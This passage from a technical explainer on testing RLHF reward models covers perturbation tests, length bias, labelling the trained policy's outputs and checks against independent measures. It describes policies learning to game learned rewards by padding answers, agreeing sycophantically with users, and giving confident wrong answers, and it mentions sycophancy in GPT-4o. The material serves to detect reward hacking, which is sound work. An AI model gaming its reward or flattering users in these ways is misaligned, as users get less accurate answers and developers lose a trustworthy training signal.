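| Add a mistaken opinion to the user's message | The correct answer keeps its lead over one that agrees with the user | The lead shrinks or reverses |

The last change alters the prompt, so the developer should compare the gap between the two answers' scores before and after the change. Preference labels don't determine how scores for different prompts relate, so a single answer's score might change for no meaningful reason.

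Small effects on the score matter because training enlarges them. If padding adds 0.5 to the score, the reward model predicts that 62% of labellers would prefer the padded version. With β = 0.1, the exact optimum multiplies the ratio of the padded version's probability to the original's by 148. In the length example, stretching a 300-word answer to 800 words by repetition would raise the score from 3 to 8, so testing one such pair would reveal an error that was not apparent from the 99.7% accuracy.

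Length can be a misleading sign of quality in real tasks too. Frick and colleagues tested how often models chose a correct answer over an incorrect one. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers the longer answer, was right 46% of the time overall and only 31% of the time on programming tasks, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the Nash learning experiment by Tsai and colleagues, one model's answers grew to more than five times their original length as its win rate rose.

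RewardBench 2 includes a related test. A request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven equally good answers. A sound reward model scores all seven above every wrong answer, and the gaps among them should be smaller than the gap between right and wrong answers. If "green" scores well above "red", training will teach the policy to say "green" for no reason. These tests also work on a model trained with DPO, using its implicit reward, and are worth running because direct methods are known to have ranking failures.

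When a test fails, the developer can show the same altered pairs to labellers. If labellers also prefer the padded version, the flaw is in the labels and the instruction needs revising. If they don't, the reward model has generalised badly, and adding their new labels to its training data should help.

These tests cover only the features somebody chose to vary. OpenAI's researchers had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but no release test measured it. An edit can also change more than intended, since removing "probably" may turn a true statement into a false one. A reward model whose scores are unaffected by each change alone might still fail on a combination of changes that appears only during training.

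### Label the trained policy's own answers

Once training begins, the developer should collect new labels on answers from the current policy and check how often the reward model predicts them. In the length example, training with β = 1 reduces the reward model's accuracy on pairs of different lengths from 99.7% to 45%. A hundred labels would be more than enough to detect a drop that large.

Razin and colleagues show how far the two kinds of accuracy can diverge. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's answers and UltraFeedback answers written by other models.

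| Share of training prompts with answers from the starting policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the model in the first row, which is the worst at judging answers from the policy it has to train. Reward models of this kind tended to train policies poorly and cause over-optimisation. The 50% mixture gained more than five points on the policy's answers and lost almost nothing on the others.

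The reward model's accuracy can also fall for the harmless reason that the trained policy's answers are all good and too similar for anyone to rank easily. The developer can check this by having two people label the same pairs. If the two people agree with each other far more often than the reward model agrees with them, the problem is in the reward model.

Which behaviour people label affects training as well as testing. Many methods for robots ask people about the segments that seem most informative, such as those on which several reward models disagree. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these segments often show behaviour the current policy would rarely produce. In their illustration, a robot is struggling to pick up blocks, and the person supervising it gets a question about not harming humans. The answer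 improves the reward model in general but doesn't help the robot pick up blocks.

They tested this in a simple task where an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. Choosing segments at random or by disagreement mostly produced questions about places the agent no longer visited. The agent learned faster when the segments came from its most recent runs. The reward learned this way differed from the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly, which guided the agent better. In simulated walking tasks, taking even 20% of the questions from the agent's whole history made learning less efficient.

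Hu and colleagues aimed to get the most training out of each label, but a developer looking for errors may still want to collect some labels on unusual behaviour. A reward model that is accurate only on outputs typical of the current policy also needs new labels as the policy changes. In the length example, the first batch of labels would almost never include the 800-word answer, and only a batch collected after some training would show that it was becoming more common.

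New labels share the weaknesses of the old ones if the same people answer the same question. They can miss rare but serious failures. They also can't reveal consequences that labellers don't see, unless the developer uses hindsight labels.

### Compare the reward with an independent measure of the aim

The last step is to save the policy at several points during training and evaluate each version with a measure that was not used to produce the reward. For the programming assistant in the earlier example, the developer could count how many users had a working program within five messages. For medical advice, doctors could check a sample of answers against the evidence. The developer can then plot this measure against the learned reward. If the reward keeps rising while the measure levels off or falls, the later training is not helping, and an earlier version is better to release.

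The measurement needs enough prompts to be reliable. Tang and colleagues prove separate bounds on the error from testing too few prompts and the error from sampling too few answers to each. For a measure between 0 and 1, with no penalty term and 95% confidence, the combined bound for 10,000 answers is 0.062 if they cover 1,000 prompts and 0.030 if each answer has its own prompt. These are worst-case limits, but sampling more answers to the same prompts still can't make up for having too few prompts.

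Getting an independent evaluation is harder than getting a large enough sample. Hiring new people to compare the trained policy with the old one helps if the original labellers had unusual tastes, but not if the new people make the same mistake. In the earlier example, labellers judged accuracy by tone, and 60% of them chose the confident but wrong answer, which gives a fitted reward gap of 0.41. If the original policy gives the wrong and the right answer equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the wrong answer 98% of the time. New evaluators who also go by tone will prefer the trained policy's answers 55% of the time. The policy will therefore appear to have improved, although its share of correct answers has fallen from 50% to 2%.

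The reward model in this example would also predict held-out and fresh labels as well as anyone could, because the people who gave them all make the same mistake. Changing only the tone of an answer could reveal that the model gives higher scores to confident answers. But showing the altered pairs to labellers would confirm that people prefer confident answers too, and a developer who treats human preference as the standard might then leave the reward model as it is. Somebody has to check the confident answers against the facts to discover that they are wrong. For questions of taste or value there may be no facts to check against, and the developer can only ask different people, ask a different question, or ask again after people have lived with the result.
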